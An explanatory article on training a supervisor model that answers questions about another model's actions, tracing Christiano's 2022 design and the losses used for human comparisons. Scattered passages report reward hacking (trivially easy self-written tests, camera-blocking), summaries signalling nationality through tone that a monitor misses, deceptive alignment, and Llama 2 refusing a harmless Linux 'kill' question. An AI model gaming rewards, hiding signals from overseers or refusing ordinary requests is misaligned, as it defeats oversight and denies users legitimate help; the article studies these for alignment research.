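# Training a supervisor model on human comparisons of its answers

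## What is a supervisor model, and how is its loss meant to be defined?

A supervisor model is a machine-learning model that answers a person's questions about what another model's actions would do, so that the person can judge those actions. The idea is part of scalable oversight, which is research on how people can keep judging AI systems whose work they can no longer check unaided. In December 2022 Paul Christiano, who had earlier helped develop the training of models on human preferences, sketched one version in a discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. Christiano's supervisor learns from a person who questions it about an answer and compares that answer with others. He defined it in a few lines of chat, and much of the difficulty lies in details he left out.

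Christiano described the need for such help in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. A model might propose a design for a particle accelerator and support it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. The person in charge could approve the design and see what happens, or refuse because she does not understand it, but refusing every such proposal would rule out many useful things the model could do. With a supervisor model, she could still make the decision herself, but first ask what the beam will do to the shielding at full power and how likely the magnets are to fail in the first year.

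In this section, the acting model is the model that proposes the accelerator, and the judge is the person. Both models are neural networks, which are long calculations with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights. The judge gives an action of the acting model a single number, the reward, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make actions with high rewards more likely. For a model that answers questions, engineers more often use a loss, a number that is large when the output is bad. Gradient descent calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, makes a small change in that direction, and repeats this on new examples. A reward is roughly a loss with the sign reversed, and Christiano used both words for the supervisor. Training changes the supervisor's weights only through this number, so the number has to reflect everything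 the designers want from the supervisor.

### The design in the 2022 discussion

Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and Alfour held their discussion on Slack on 11 December 2022. Conjecture published the transcript as *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*, part of a series intended to make positions and disagreements public, according to Miotti (2023) in *2022 Conjecture AI Discussions*. They improvised several of their definitions as they typed, and Christiano said he was describing the simplest plan he could and that his favourite plan would be more complicated. They called the acting model "RL-AI" or "PlanningAI" and the supervisor "SupAI".

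Christiano's case for having a supervisor starts with developers sampling the acting model's decisions at random and people judging them with help from AI assistants. Suppose the judging is good enough that any action the model "knows" people would dislike on reflection predictably gets a low reward. Then the reward ranks actions by how good they are, and gradient descent selects a model that tries to produce good ones. He named two main ways this could fail. The judging may be too weak, or training may produce a deceptively aligned model, one that earns high rewards only to serve its own long-term aims and pursues those aims once conditions differ from training. He offered the supervisor as a remedy for weak judging, not for deception.

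Alfour doubted that the supervisor could keep up with the acting model. He imagined a judge and supervisor who can assess plans reaching one day ahead. The acting model learns to avoid bad plans of that length, but then it becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes a bad plan on that scale, which the judge approves. Christiano replied that the story leaves out the step that matters, which is how the acting model gains its new ability and why the supervisor cannot gain from the same source. Alfour answered that the ability comes from experience. For example, the acting model goes online, finds ten teaching techniques, tries them, and finds that the tenth works. He asked how a supervisor that only answers questions would learn that.

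Christiano's reply was to put both models on one network. A head is the last part of a network, which turns its internal calculations into one particular kind of output. In his design the supervisor is a head on the same model as the acting model and learns from all the same episodes. His messages add up to a round of training of roughly this form:

1. The acting model proposes an action, such as turning on a machine.
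2. The judge asks the supervisor what will happen if the machine goes on, and questions it about its answers.
3. She gives the action a reward based on the consequences she now expects. This number trains the acting model.
4. She assesses the accuracy of the supervisor's answers, again with the supervisor's help. This number trains the supervisor.
5. If the action goes ahead, both models receive whatever information comes back.

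In the running example, the acting model can consult a calculator. If it does, the supervisor also receives the result, and both can revise their predictions. The acting model learns to consult the calculator only when the supervisor's account, given before the result is known, makes this look like a good idea. Christiano expected the judge to give the model a low reward if it used a calculator in a way that produced information useful for killing everyone but useless for understanding plans. He added that a plan by Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI at the time, differs from his on data sharing.

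The supervisor therefore has access to anything the acting model learns by trial, but Christiano said he was "really focused on" the case where the acting model implicitly understands something about a plan and the supervisor's answers don't draw on it. Alfour had summed up the supervisor as a language model with access to the acting model's internals. Christiano corrected him on one point, saying that developers train the shared internals for both jobs from the start instead of adding a language model to a finished acting model.

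He also set the standard that the supervisor's answers "should be at least as correct as RL-AI's implicit beliefs", where an implicit belief is information that the acting model uses in choosing actions, whether or not anyone can get the model to state it. Neither model has to be right about everything. In support, he argued that gradient descent could produce a supervisor that reports those beliefs, so it will produce a different one only if that one has a lower loss. This assumes that gradient descent will find the honest supervisor when it has the lowest loss, which training does not guarantee. More importantly, the argument depends on how the loss is defined. If answers that the judge will accept score better than answers that match the acting model's information, the same argument implies that training will produce a supervisor that gives the acceptable answers.

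Alfour's main worry was that the acting model's implicit beliefs would stop mattering much. He expected the system that makes predictions and takes actions to grow beyond that model, through tools, stored notes or a successor that the model builds. Christiano called this a "buck-passing" problem. If aligning the acting model is hard only because it will build a second system that is hard to align, someone still has to explain why the second system is hard to align. He did grant that a single model working with only pencil and paper can carry out kinds of thinking that do not happen inside the model. This was still their main disagreement when they ran out of time, so they examined the definition of the loss less than they might have.

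### What the definition fixes and what it leaves open

Alfour wrote in his notes that "assisted human evaluation of the consequences of plans" meant that the judge and the supervisor like the result, so the reward is high. For the accuracy of answers, he wrote only a question mark, and Christiano supplied the missing definition. Suppose the supervisor answers a question Q with A. The judge can question the supervisor to understand how good A is, and can compare A with other possible answers, A′. Christiano wrote that this "defines the loss function for SupAI."

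This names a person and a procedure. It does not yet give a quantity that a computer could make smaller.

The first problem is where to get the alternative answer, A′. It could be another sample from the supervisor, an answer from a rival model rewarded for beating the supervisor, or the judge's own guess. If the question is about the temperature of a room, almost any answer beats "the room will be hotter than the sun", so the supervisor learns almost nothing from winning. But if A′ differs from A by only five percentage points, the judge may be unable to tell which is better.

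Her preference also has to be converted into a number, because gradient descent reduces a numerical loss and "A is better than A′" is only an ordering. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the difference between the two answers' scores to calculate the probability that she prefers one to the other.

Whether A is right could depend on what actually happens in the room, what the acting model implicitly believes will happen, or what the judge concludes once she has finished asking questions. Christiano stated his goal in terms of implicit beliefs and his loss in terms of the judge's conclusions. He did not say whether she may wait and read the thermometer before she compares the answers. He usually imagined "process-based" feedback for the acting model, in which the judge sets the reward before she sees any result, but he did not apply this idea to the supervisor's answers.

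The omission matters for Christiano's claim about calibration. Alfour asked why the supervisor should be well calibrated, meaning that events to which it gives a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Christiano answered that gradient descent would correct any systematic over- or underconfidence, because the correction lowers the loss. But correcting overconfidence lowers the loss only if the judge can detect it when comparing answers. That will be hard for a judge who never learns how things turned out and relies mainly on what the supervisor says.

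It remains unclear what help the human judge gets. Alfour asked whether the supervisor would act to make itself easier to understand, or whether people would inspect its internals and try neighbouring prompts. Christiano eventually replied with an example of a question and an answer, but didn't choose between these kinds of help. He had already said that a human who interacts with the supervisor determines both the reward and the loss. The supervisor can therefore influence how its own answers are judged, and the exchange leaves open how far the judge should discount what it tells her about them.

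### Temperatures and rewards

Alfour understood the answers differently. He asked whether Christiano's phrase "A is the answer to question Q" meant "Action A yields reward R". The letter A may have caused some of the confusion, since it stood for an answer in Christiano's message and an action in Alfour's. But a few messages later, Alfour put the same idea in plain words, saying that the supervisor should be able to say when the acting model will get a low reward, and that developers should stop the training if it predicts this badly. Christiano asked what counted as a "good prediction", and said that poor predictions would just be a limit on the model's capabilities and no reason to stop.

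He then replied to the original question with an example in which a person asks the supervisor what will happen to the temperature in the room if they turn on the machine. An answer would be a 30% chance that it falls and a 70% chance that it stays the same. He thought that neither model could reliably predict when the acting model gets a high or a low reward, "since that's a complicated empirical question".

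The example separates consequence questions, about what will happen in the world if someone takes an action, from reward questions, about what reward the action will or should receive. Christiano's supervisor answers consequence questions, and the judge turns the answers into a reward. His stated reason for leaving rewards out is weaker than the example, though. The temperature of a room can be a complicated empirical question too, but the supervisor handles it by giving probabilities, and it could do the same for rewards.

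A reward is also, in one sense, an event in the world, because the judge will enter a number. But she consults the supervisor first, because she does not yet know what the number should be. When she compares "this action deserves 0.9" with "this action deserves 0.2", it is not obvious what the better answer should match. The exchange did not address this.

### The earlier idea of approval-directed agents

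Christiano's earlier work centred on something like the reward question. His 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, describes an agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Any agent that chooses this way is approval-directed. A goal-directed agent instead picks whatever action it expects to bring about some outcome, whether or not anyone would have approved of it beforehand.

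In the easiest version, the essay supposes a system that can assign a probability to any sentence. Designers ask it what Hugh would answer if he understood the situation, had a few hours to think, and had to rate how good action *a* is from 0 to 1. A program repeats this for every action and takes the one with the highest expected answer. This question is about a rating, and is quite close to what Alfour took Christiano to mean eight years later. It avoids some of the puzzle because it has a definite target, Hugh's hypothetical verdict after hours of thought, whereas the 2022 judge gives her verdict in real time with the supervisor available to help.

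Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so his decisions are limited by whichever of them is less capable. In chess, he would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not actually be good. Christiano's remedy was to make Hugh more capable. In the hypothetical rating process, Hugh can have a very long time, powerful computers, many assistants and hindsight, and Arthur can advise him as he rates. The supervisor of 2022 seems to develop the idea of having Arthur advise Hugh. According to a companion essay on Arbital, agents of this type have only as much foresight as their users. The users must therefore be roughly the agents' intellectual peers, though they may use other such agents to keep up. In a comment there, Ryan Carey objected that an agent can still choose an unforeseen and catastrophic action if it searches hard for the highest-rated action instead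 of merely sampling from the kinds of thing humans do.

The 2014 essay also shows that an agent's choices can depend heavily on how the overseer turns an opinion into a number. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, Arthur drives, because driving is most likely to be best and the ratings don't reflect how bad a collapse would be. Christiano suggested that Hugh could mark down risky behaviour in advance, or penalise a wrong crossing heavily and excess caution only slightly, and should probably do both.

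Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a close relative of the idea into experiments at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the sum of present and future rewards. In their method the agent maximises only the reward for its next action, and all its foresight has to come from an overseer:

$$\pi(s) = \operatorname{argmax}_a \left( r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \right)$$

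Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward in situation *s* and $r^A$ is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much action *a* improves future prospects. The overseer must not base that estimate on the observed results of the action. In one test, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, which raised its measured reward but led to bad code. The new method lowered its measured reward but improved its score on good held-out tests.

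A second test bears on Christiano's choice between process-based and outcome-based feedback, which he had said was unlikely to matter to the discussion. A model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then used the summaries to decide on them. The data rewarded decisions that followed nationality. Ordinary training produced summaries that conveyed nationality through their tone, which a monitor would not see, and the new method did not. But the hidden signalling came back when the researchers let a frozen copy of the decision-maker finish the task and based approval on its decision. Hindsight, which the 2014 essay counted among Hugh's resources, can evidently bring back the problem that approval was meant to prevent. The method also does not prevent single actions that fool the overseer, as Farquhar and colleagues say, and a supervisor would have to deal with those.

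In most of these experiments, the designers wrote the approval signal themselves or had a fixed model supply it. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with learned classifiers in the smallest of the environments, a grid on which an agent can block a camera and so collect a reward twice. In the original team's released results, ordinary training ended in cheating 91.5% of the time, while exact approval produced no cheating and led to the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath's best learned approval also produced no cheating, but it led to the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. He attributes this to too little optimisation, which is plausible because that run had 1,536 training steps, against about a million in the original. An agent that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn to cheat, so the absence of cheating is very little evidence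 about learned approval.

### Reward models and model judges today

The standard way of training language models on human preferences already has several of these parts. A reward model, which is a learned function fitted to human judgements, scores each response. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a "value head" attached to the language model often predicts the reward still to come, and training uses this prediction to determine whether a response did better or worse than expected. The value head is a second head on the acting model's own network, and its output is a number. Alfour's reading of the supervisor was thus a fair description of something developers routinely build, but a value head gives the judge no information about the temperature of the room.

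*EnGRICH* (2026) trains a generative reward model, which reads two responses, writes a critique and then picks one. It uses human critiques to improve the model's critiques. Training therefore draws on a person's reasons as well as her choice, as it might when a judge questions a supervisor. But the critiques compare two finished responses, whereas Christiano's judge would compare two claims about what an action will cause.

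Several recent methods also use one model both to act and to judge. In *AudioRSI* (2026), an audio reasoning model compares pairs of its own candidate lines of reasoning, and a candidate's self-critique reward is its average result against the others in its group. This settles two matters that Christiano left open: the alternatives are further samples from the same model, and the number is an average over comparisons. The model replaces the human judge, though the total reward also includes a separate reward for correct final answers. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), the judge is a frozen copy of the model from before training, so it gains nothing from what the acting model learns. Alfour feared this gap between the two, and Christiano's shared network is supposed to prevent it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, lists further cases, including a translation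 system that alternates one pretrained model between the roles of actor and judge.

The closest work to the two-headed design may be *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), in which a single model solves mathematics problems and criticises its own steps as it goes. Training it only on rewards for answers and format modestly improved its detection of errors. Adding a separate reward for the critiques improved it much more, raising the share of its work that the model marked as wrong from 4% before reinforcement learning to 21%, against a true share of 29%. In this system, at least, getting better at the task did not by itself make the model a good critic, which fits Christiano's decision to give the supervisor its own training signal. The critiques of the mathematics could be checked against known answers, whereas the accelerator would have to rely on the judge's comparisons.

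## How does a choice between two answers become a loss?

Suppose the judge asks what the beam will do to the shielding at full power and gets two answers, A and A′. She could score each out of 100, and training could use those scores directly. Developers usually ask her which answer is better instead, because people tend to compare answers more reliably than they score them. The developers then have to infer scores from her choices.

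Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, measured the difference between scoring items and comparing them, using seven small tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do piecework online. One hundred people did each task. The researchers randomly assigned each person either to give a number for every item or to say which of two items had the larger number. To count mistakes the same way for both groups, they turned the numbers into choices by checking which of two neighbouring items a person had rated higher. People who estimated how much of a box a circle filled got the order wrong 18% of the time, while people who picked the fuller box got it wrong 6% of the time. For distances between cities, the figures were 46% and 17%. Comparing helped less with counting spelling mistakes (46% and 40%), but it had the lower error and took less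 time in all seven tasks.

Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by first rating each of them, so putting a person's ratings in order may not reproduce the choices they would make directly. Ratings are also distorted when one judge marks generously or another gets stricter as the afternoon goes on, and a side-by-side choice cancels both effects.

The drawback is that a comparison yields a single bit, whereas a mark out of 100 can take a hundred values. In the statistical models that Shah and colleagues analysed, the error in the estimated scores shrinks at the same rate as either comparisons or marks are added, so the better method depends on how noisy each is. They suggest measuring the noise on a few items with known answers. For a supervisor, those could be questions about machines that somebody has already switched on. Their own tasks took people minutes, though,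 and comparing two accounts of radiation damage is a different kind of task.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, starts by giving each answer a positive strength. An answer's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, writes each strength as $e^{s}$, so that the score *s* can be any number, positive or negative. The rest is algebra:

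$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{s(A)}}{e^{s(A)} + e^{s(A')}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(A) - s(A'))}} = \sigma\big(s(A) - s(A')\big)$$

The middle step divides the top and bottom by $e^{s(A)}$, which leaves only the difference between the scores. Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the scores are equal.

The scores come from fitting. A good set of scores makes the choices that judges actually made look probable. The probability of many independent choices is a product, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so training can handle one choice at a time. Reversing the sign gives a number to make smaller:

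$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(s(\text{chosen}) - s(\text{rejected})\big)$$

Say the current scores are 1.2 for A and 0.4 for A′. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts that a judge will prefer A 69% of the time. The loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, if she chooses A, and −ln 0.31, or 1.17, if she chooses A′. Gradient descent then raises the score of the answer she chose and lowers the score of the other. The change is bigger if she chose A′, because the model gave that choice a lower probability.

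Judges disagree with each other, and one judge may choose differently on different days. If a fraction *f* of the choices go to A, and Δ is A's score minus B's, the average loss has slope σ(Δ) − *f*, where σ(Δ) is the predicted fraction. Training therefore raises Δ when the prediction is below *f* and lowers it when the prediction is above *f*, until the two are equal at Δ = ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)). If judges choose A 70% of the time, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, so the scores in the example were nearly right. The average loss at that gap is still 0.61, because the scores can't show which judges will choose B.

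The slope also explains why a model learns so little from an absurd alternative. If A already scores 6 points higher than "the room will be hotter than the sun", the predicted preference for A is 99.75%. When the judge chooses A, the slope is −0.0025 and the scores hardly change.

Taking the logarithm changes which scores are best. Lambert points out that maximising the average probability of the observed choices is a different objective from maximising their average log-probability. If 70% of choices go to A, the average probability without the logarithm is 0.7σ(Δ) + 0.3(1 − σ(Δ)), which keeps growing as the gap Δ widens. The best gap would be infinite, and the scores would no longer reflect the 30% of choices that went to B.

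Even with the logarithm, a unanimous vote for A has no finite best gap, so the scores keep moving apart for as long as training continues. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017), which used this loss to train simulated robots and game-playing agents, addressed a related weakness. Under the plain formula, the chance of a mistaken choice approaches zero as the gap grows, but people sometimes press the wrong button however obvious the answer is. The paper therefore assumes that a judge answers at random 10% of the time. The predicted preference then never exceeds 95%, and the loss from a single mistaken choice never exceeds −ln 0.05, or about 3.

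### What the choices leave undetermined

Adding 100 to both scores in the example makes them 101.2 and 100.4. The gap is still 0.8, so every prediction and every loss stays the same. This holds for any constant added to the scores of all the answers to one question, and the constant can differ between questions. Two judges who pick the same winner therefore produce the same data, even if one finds both accounts of the shielding excellent and the other finds both dreadful.

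More comparisons of the same kind don't determine the overall level of a question's scores. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, set the level by convention, requiring the scores for each question to sum to zero. Christiano and colleagues rescaled theirs to an average of zero for the same reason. In practice, a trained network will give the answers to each question some definite level, but that level comes from the network rather than the judge. Scores of 1.2 for an answer on shielding and 0.3 for one on magnets are therefore no reason to trust the supervisor more about shielding. A developer who wants to know whether an answer is good enough to act on needs another method, perhaps including a fixed answer such as "I can't tell" in the comparisons for every question and seeing which answers beat it.

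The size of the gap between two answers' scores is also easy to misread, because it measures how reliably judges choose, which may have little to do with how much is at stake. A judge who can see a thermometer will nearly always pick the more accurate of two answers about the room's temperature, even if they differ by only one degree, so the gap will be large. But if two answers disagree about whether the shielding will fail and she can't follow either argument, she will choose almost at random, and the gap will be close to zero.

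The formula also places all the answers to a question on a single scale, so no set of scores can fit a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Ties and strengths of preference

A judge may find A and A′ equally good. Such a tie usually counts as half a choice for each. In the example, the loss for a tie is the average of 0.37 and 1.17, which is 0.77, and it falls to 0.69 as the two scores become equal. Luo and colleagues mention two older statistical models, by Rao and Kupper and by Davidson, that give ties their own probability.

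When people didn't prefer either option, Christiano and colleagues let them mark the pair as "equally good" or as one they couldn't compare, and discarded the pairs they couldn't compare. This distinction matters a lot for a supervisor, because if a judge marks a true answer and a false one as equal when she can't assess either, training pulls their scores together.

Many developers also ask how much better the winner is. Meta's Llama 2 team built this into the loss by subtracting a margin *m* from the gap, larger for stronger preferences:

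$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(s(\text{chosen}) - s(\text{rejected}) - m\big)$$

With a gap of 0.8 and a margin of 1, the loss for choosing A is now 0.80 instead of 0.37, so training keeps pushing the scores apart after an ordinary comparison would have mostly stopped doing so. But the logistic curve no longer converts the fitted gap into a win rate. According to Lambert, the team dropped the margin in Llama 3 because its improvements diminished at larger scale, and most developers reduce graded preferences to a winner and a loser.

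Rankings are another way to get more information from a judge's time. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, people ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. Lambert reports that the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled pairs from the same prompt into the data as though they were unrelated. The team instead averaged the loss over all the pairs from a prompt, so that a prompt with nine responses counted no more than a prompt with four.

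Luo and colleagues show theoretically why clear preferences help. They bound the regret, meaning the quality lost by picking the answer with the highest estimated score instead of the truly best one, by a power of the squared error in the scores. The power is one third if nothing ensures that the best answer wins clearly, and it approaches one as that answer's lead becomes clear on almost every question. For a squared error of 0.001, a power of one third gives a bound of 0.1 and a power of one gives 0.001, ignoring constants. The bound tightens because even rough scores are enough to identify an answer that is far ahead. But the lead depends on the question and the judge, so a developer can't create it by pairing every good answer with a silly one.

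### The scorer and the writer

This process trains a model that scores answers, whereas the supervisor writes them. The two are easy to confuse because both learn from the same comparisons and may start as copies of one language model. Lambert describes the usual reward model as a language model with an added head that outputs a single number. The loss of 0.37 in the example measures how well the scorer predicted the judge's choice. It does not measure how well the supervisor wrote A, and it would be just as low if both answers were terrible.

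Christiano wrote in 2022 that the judge's comparisons define the supervisor's loss, but he left out this step. The supervisor needs its own objective, and a low loss for the scorer does not guarantee a good one. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) calls this problem "objective mismatch". Developers train the scorer to agree with stored comparisons, train the writer to get high scores, and then test the writer on something else, so improving one result does not necessarily improve the others. The paper reports that reward models typically agreed with held-out human choices only 60–75% of the time. As one example of what can go wrong, it describes how Llama 2's chat model refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program.

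### Three routes to a trained supervisor

The most direct way to train the supervisor is to reward it for winning. It writes two answers, the judge picks one, and reinforcement learning makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely. If a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0, the expected reward is the supervisor's win rate against whatever it is compared with. This method needs no scorer and doesn't assume a logistic curve, but it needs a judge at every training step. Christiano and colleagues rejected direct human rewards for this reason, calling them prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

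Their solution was to fit a reward model to a limited number of comparisons and let the reward model stand in for the judge. For language models, developers usually add a penalty for straying from the model they started with. Write π(*a*|*q*) for the probability that the supervisor gives answer *a* to question *q*, and π_ref for the starting model. Reinforcement learning then looks for the supervisor that maximises

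$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[s(q,a)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL term measures how far the supervisor's distribution of answers has moved from the original one, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Using a score instead of a win rate gives the supervisor a slightly stronger incentive to produce extreme answers. If its answers already win 90% of the time, it can gain at most another 0.1 in win rate, but going from 90% to 99% adds 2.4 points of score. Extreme answers are also likely to be the ones with the fewest comparisons in the scorer's training data.

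Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train the writer on the comparisons without a separate scorer or any reinforcement learning. Their starting point is that the objective above has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives in this form, with *s* for the reward:

$$\pi^*(a|q) = \frac{1}{Z(q)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|q)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{s(q,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

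The best supervisor's probability for each answer is the original probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's score, then divided by Z(*q*) so that the probabilities add up to one. If A scores 0.8 higher than A′ and β = 1, A becomes 2.2 times as likely relative to A′ as it was before training. With β = 0.1, it becomes about 3,000 times as likely.

The equation also works backwards, giving the score that would make a particular supervisor the best one:

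$$s(q,a) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(a|q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|q)} + \beta \ln Z(q)$$

Calculating Z(*q*) would mean adding up over every possible answer, which is hopeless. But it is the same for all the answers to a question, so it is precisely the kind of constant that comparisons leave undetermined, and it cancels as soon as one score is subtracted from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO) when the judge chose A:

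$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(A|q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A|q)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(A'|q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A'|q)}\right)$$

At the start of training, the supervisor is identical to the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as A becomes more likely relative to A′. The same network both writes and scores the answers. Rafailov and colleagues report that the method did about as well as reinforcement learning or better, with almost no tuning.

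The loss depends only on how much the probability of A has changed relative to that of A′, so the loss can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the probability of A′ falls faster. The lost probability then goes to answers that no judge has compared. Rafailov and colleagues left open how the trained model behaves outside its training data and whether it over-optimises in its own way. Lambert and Calandra think that merging the two models removes one source of mismatch but introduces others.

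In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all their comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout it. As the agent improved, it reached situations that the early comparisons did not cover, and the learned reward captured only part of the real goal. In Pong, an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. A supervisor trained on comparisons of its earlier answers could have the same problem, whichever training method its developers choose. The problem is easiest to overlook with DPO, which never requires the model to write anything new during training.

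### WebGPT

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, applied these methods to a model that, like the supervisor, answers questions. They let GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, search the web in a text-only browser and write paragraph-length answers with supporting quotations. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a forum on Reddit. The model first learned to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations. Paid contractors then made about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, which took an average of ten minutes each, or about 3,600 hours in total.

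To compare two answers, a contractor rated how trustworthy the sources were, marked how well they supported each claim, and gave a final verdict on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Training used only the final verdict, merging "much better" with "better" and counting a tie as half a choice for each answer. The team also trained the reward model to predict the other annotations, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. Two contractors agreed 73% of the time.

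The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. On the Bradley-Terry scale, these are gaps of 0.24 and 0.80. Picking the best of 64 uses the comparisons without changing the model that writes the answers. People preferred answers picked this way to those of a model trained only to imitate people 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods added little. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons for these results, including that reinforcement learning more easily exploits flaws in the reward model.

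The contractors judged whether the quoted sources supported each claim instead of checking the facts themselves, which is easier and gives more consistent results. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that this rewards a model for picking sources that contractors will find convincing, whether or not those sources fairly represent the evidence. A supervisor that predicts what a new accelerator will do can't quote a web page about the outcome, so its judge would have less evidence to work from than the contractors did.

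### Pairwise and pointwise losses

Shah and colleagues showed that people can make fewer mistakes when they compare than when they rate. This doesn't show that a pairwise loss, which depends only on differences between answers, works better than a pointwise loss, which fits each rating directly. One can test that separately by training with each loss on the same ratings.

Christiano and colleagues included an early test of this kind in their 2017 work. Their agents learned from people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. About 700 choices were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks, and a one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900, although no reward function existed for that task. In one variation, the researchers replaced the comparisons with each clip's exact total reward from the simulator and fitted the reward model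 to those totals. An exact total contains more information than a choice, yet comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. The researchers attributed this to the scale of the rewards, which varied a great deal and made the totals hard to fit. On Atari games, where they had clipped the rewards to a narrow range, neither method was consistently better. No person gave a rating in this test, so it did not measure human consistency. The researchers based their view that people compare more consistently than they score on their experience collecting the data.

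In September 2026, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, worked out conditions under which a pairwise loss provably helps. They suppose that the true rating of an answer is the sum of two parts:

$$r(q,a) = f(q,a) + b(q)$$

The first part, r(*q*,A), depends on the answer and is what the model should learn. The second, *b*, depends only on the question, as when a judge marks every answer about shielding harshly. A pointwise loss has to fit the sum of the two, but a pairwise loss fits only r(*q*,A) − r(*q*,A′), because *b* is the same for both answers and cancels. This is the same undetermined constant as before, and losing it helps here because the model shouldn't learn it.

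The size of the advantage depends on what the model can represent. If it must choose from a finite list of scoring functions, none of which can express *b*, the pointwise guarantee, unlike the pairwise guarantee, contains an error term that more data never removes. Lee and colleagues also construct a case in which the pairwise method soon finds the best answers while the pointwise method keeps missing some. When scores are a weighted sum of known features, neither method is always better. If *b* is zero and most of the answers to a question are equally good, few pairs carry any information, but the ratings still allow comparisons across questions. In Lee and colleagues' simulations of that situation, the pointwise method did better every time, but this advantage disappeared as *b* grew.

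They tested both methods on language-model answers to 1,000 prompts, with ratings from three existing reward models. With at least 64 rated answers per prompt, the pairwise method had clearly lower regret for all three. With 512, it was lower by 10%, 13% and 24%. But which method was preferable depended on the number of answers, and a human judge will never compare 64 answers to one question about shielding. The theory covers squared errors on numerical ratings, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether it carries over to the Bradley-Terry loss. So for a supervisor trained by people, the case for comparisons still rests mainly on the evidence about human error, though a likely further benefit is that they cancel out a judge's harshness.

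### Reward models that give reasons

Most reward models still use the Bradley-Terry loss and output a single number. When someone can check the answers, developers sometimes skip comparisons and train a model to predict whether each answer, or each step in it, is correct. This works better for mathematics than for a forecast such as "a 30% chance that the temperature falls", which a single thermometer reading can't confirm or refute.

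Generative reward models write a critique before choosing between answers. Lambert says they tend to score lower than ordinary reward models on standard tests, but *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as more accurate and robust. Lambert's examples are mostly from 2024, so the newer paper is probably closer to how these models perform now.

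Developers commonly train these models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the final choice matches the human one and 0 when it doesn't. This again maximizes the average probability of the human choice, without the logarithm. If 70% of judges prefer A, the model's expected reward is highest when it always chooses A, so its choice no longer shows how divided the judges were.

Another problem is that a model choosing between two answers will be right half the time by guessing. Wang and colleagues compared models' written reasons with human critiques of the same answers, and found that roughly 20–30% of correct choices came with flawed reasons, even in strong models. The figure was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for a much smaller model built for judging. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model made the comparisons and was validated on only 49 hand-labelled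 examples. They found very few correct choices with flawed reasons in mathematics, where a wrong method seldom leads to the right answer.

To fix this, the researchers give a bonus when the choice is right and the main points of the critique match a person's. On a held-out set of human comparisons, models trained this way did consistently better than models rewarded for the choice alone. Human critiques are expensive, so the researchers also trained another model to predict the bonus for comparisons without one. They kept updating this model during training because the critiques it assessed kept changing.

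## What does training aim at when the comparisons conflict?

If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can match all three choices. Training can still proceed, because the Bradley-Terry loss has a minimum and gradient descent moves towards it. Another of Christiano's early essays, *Optimizing with comparisons* (on Arbital), considers what training should aim at in such a case.

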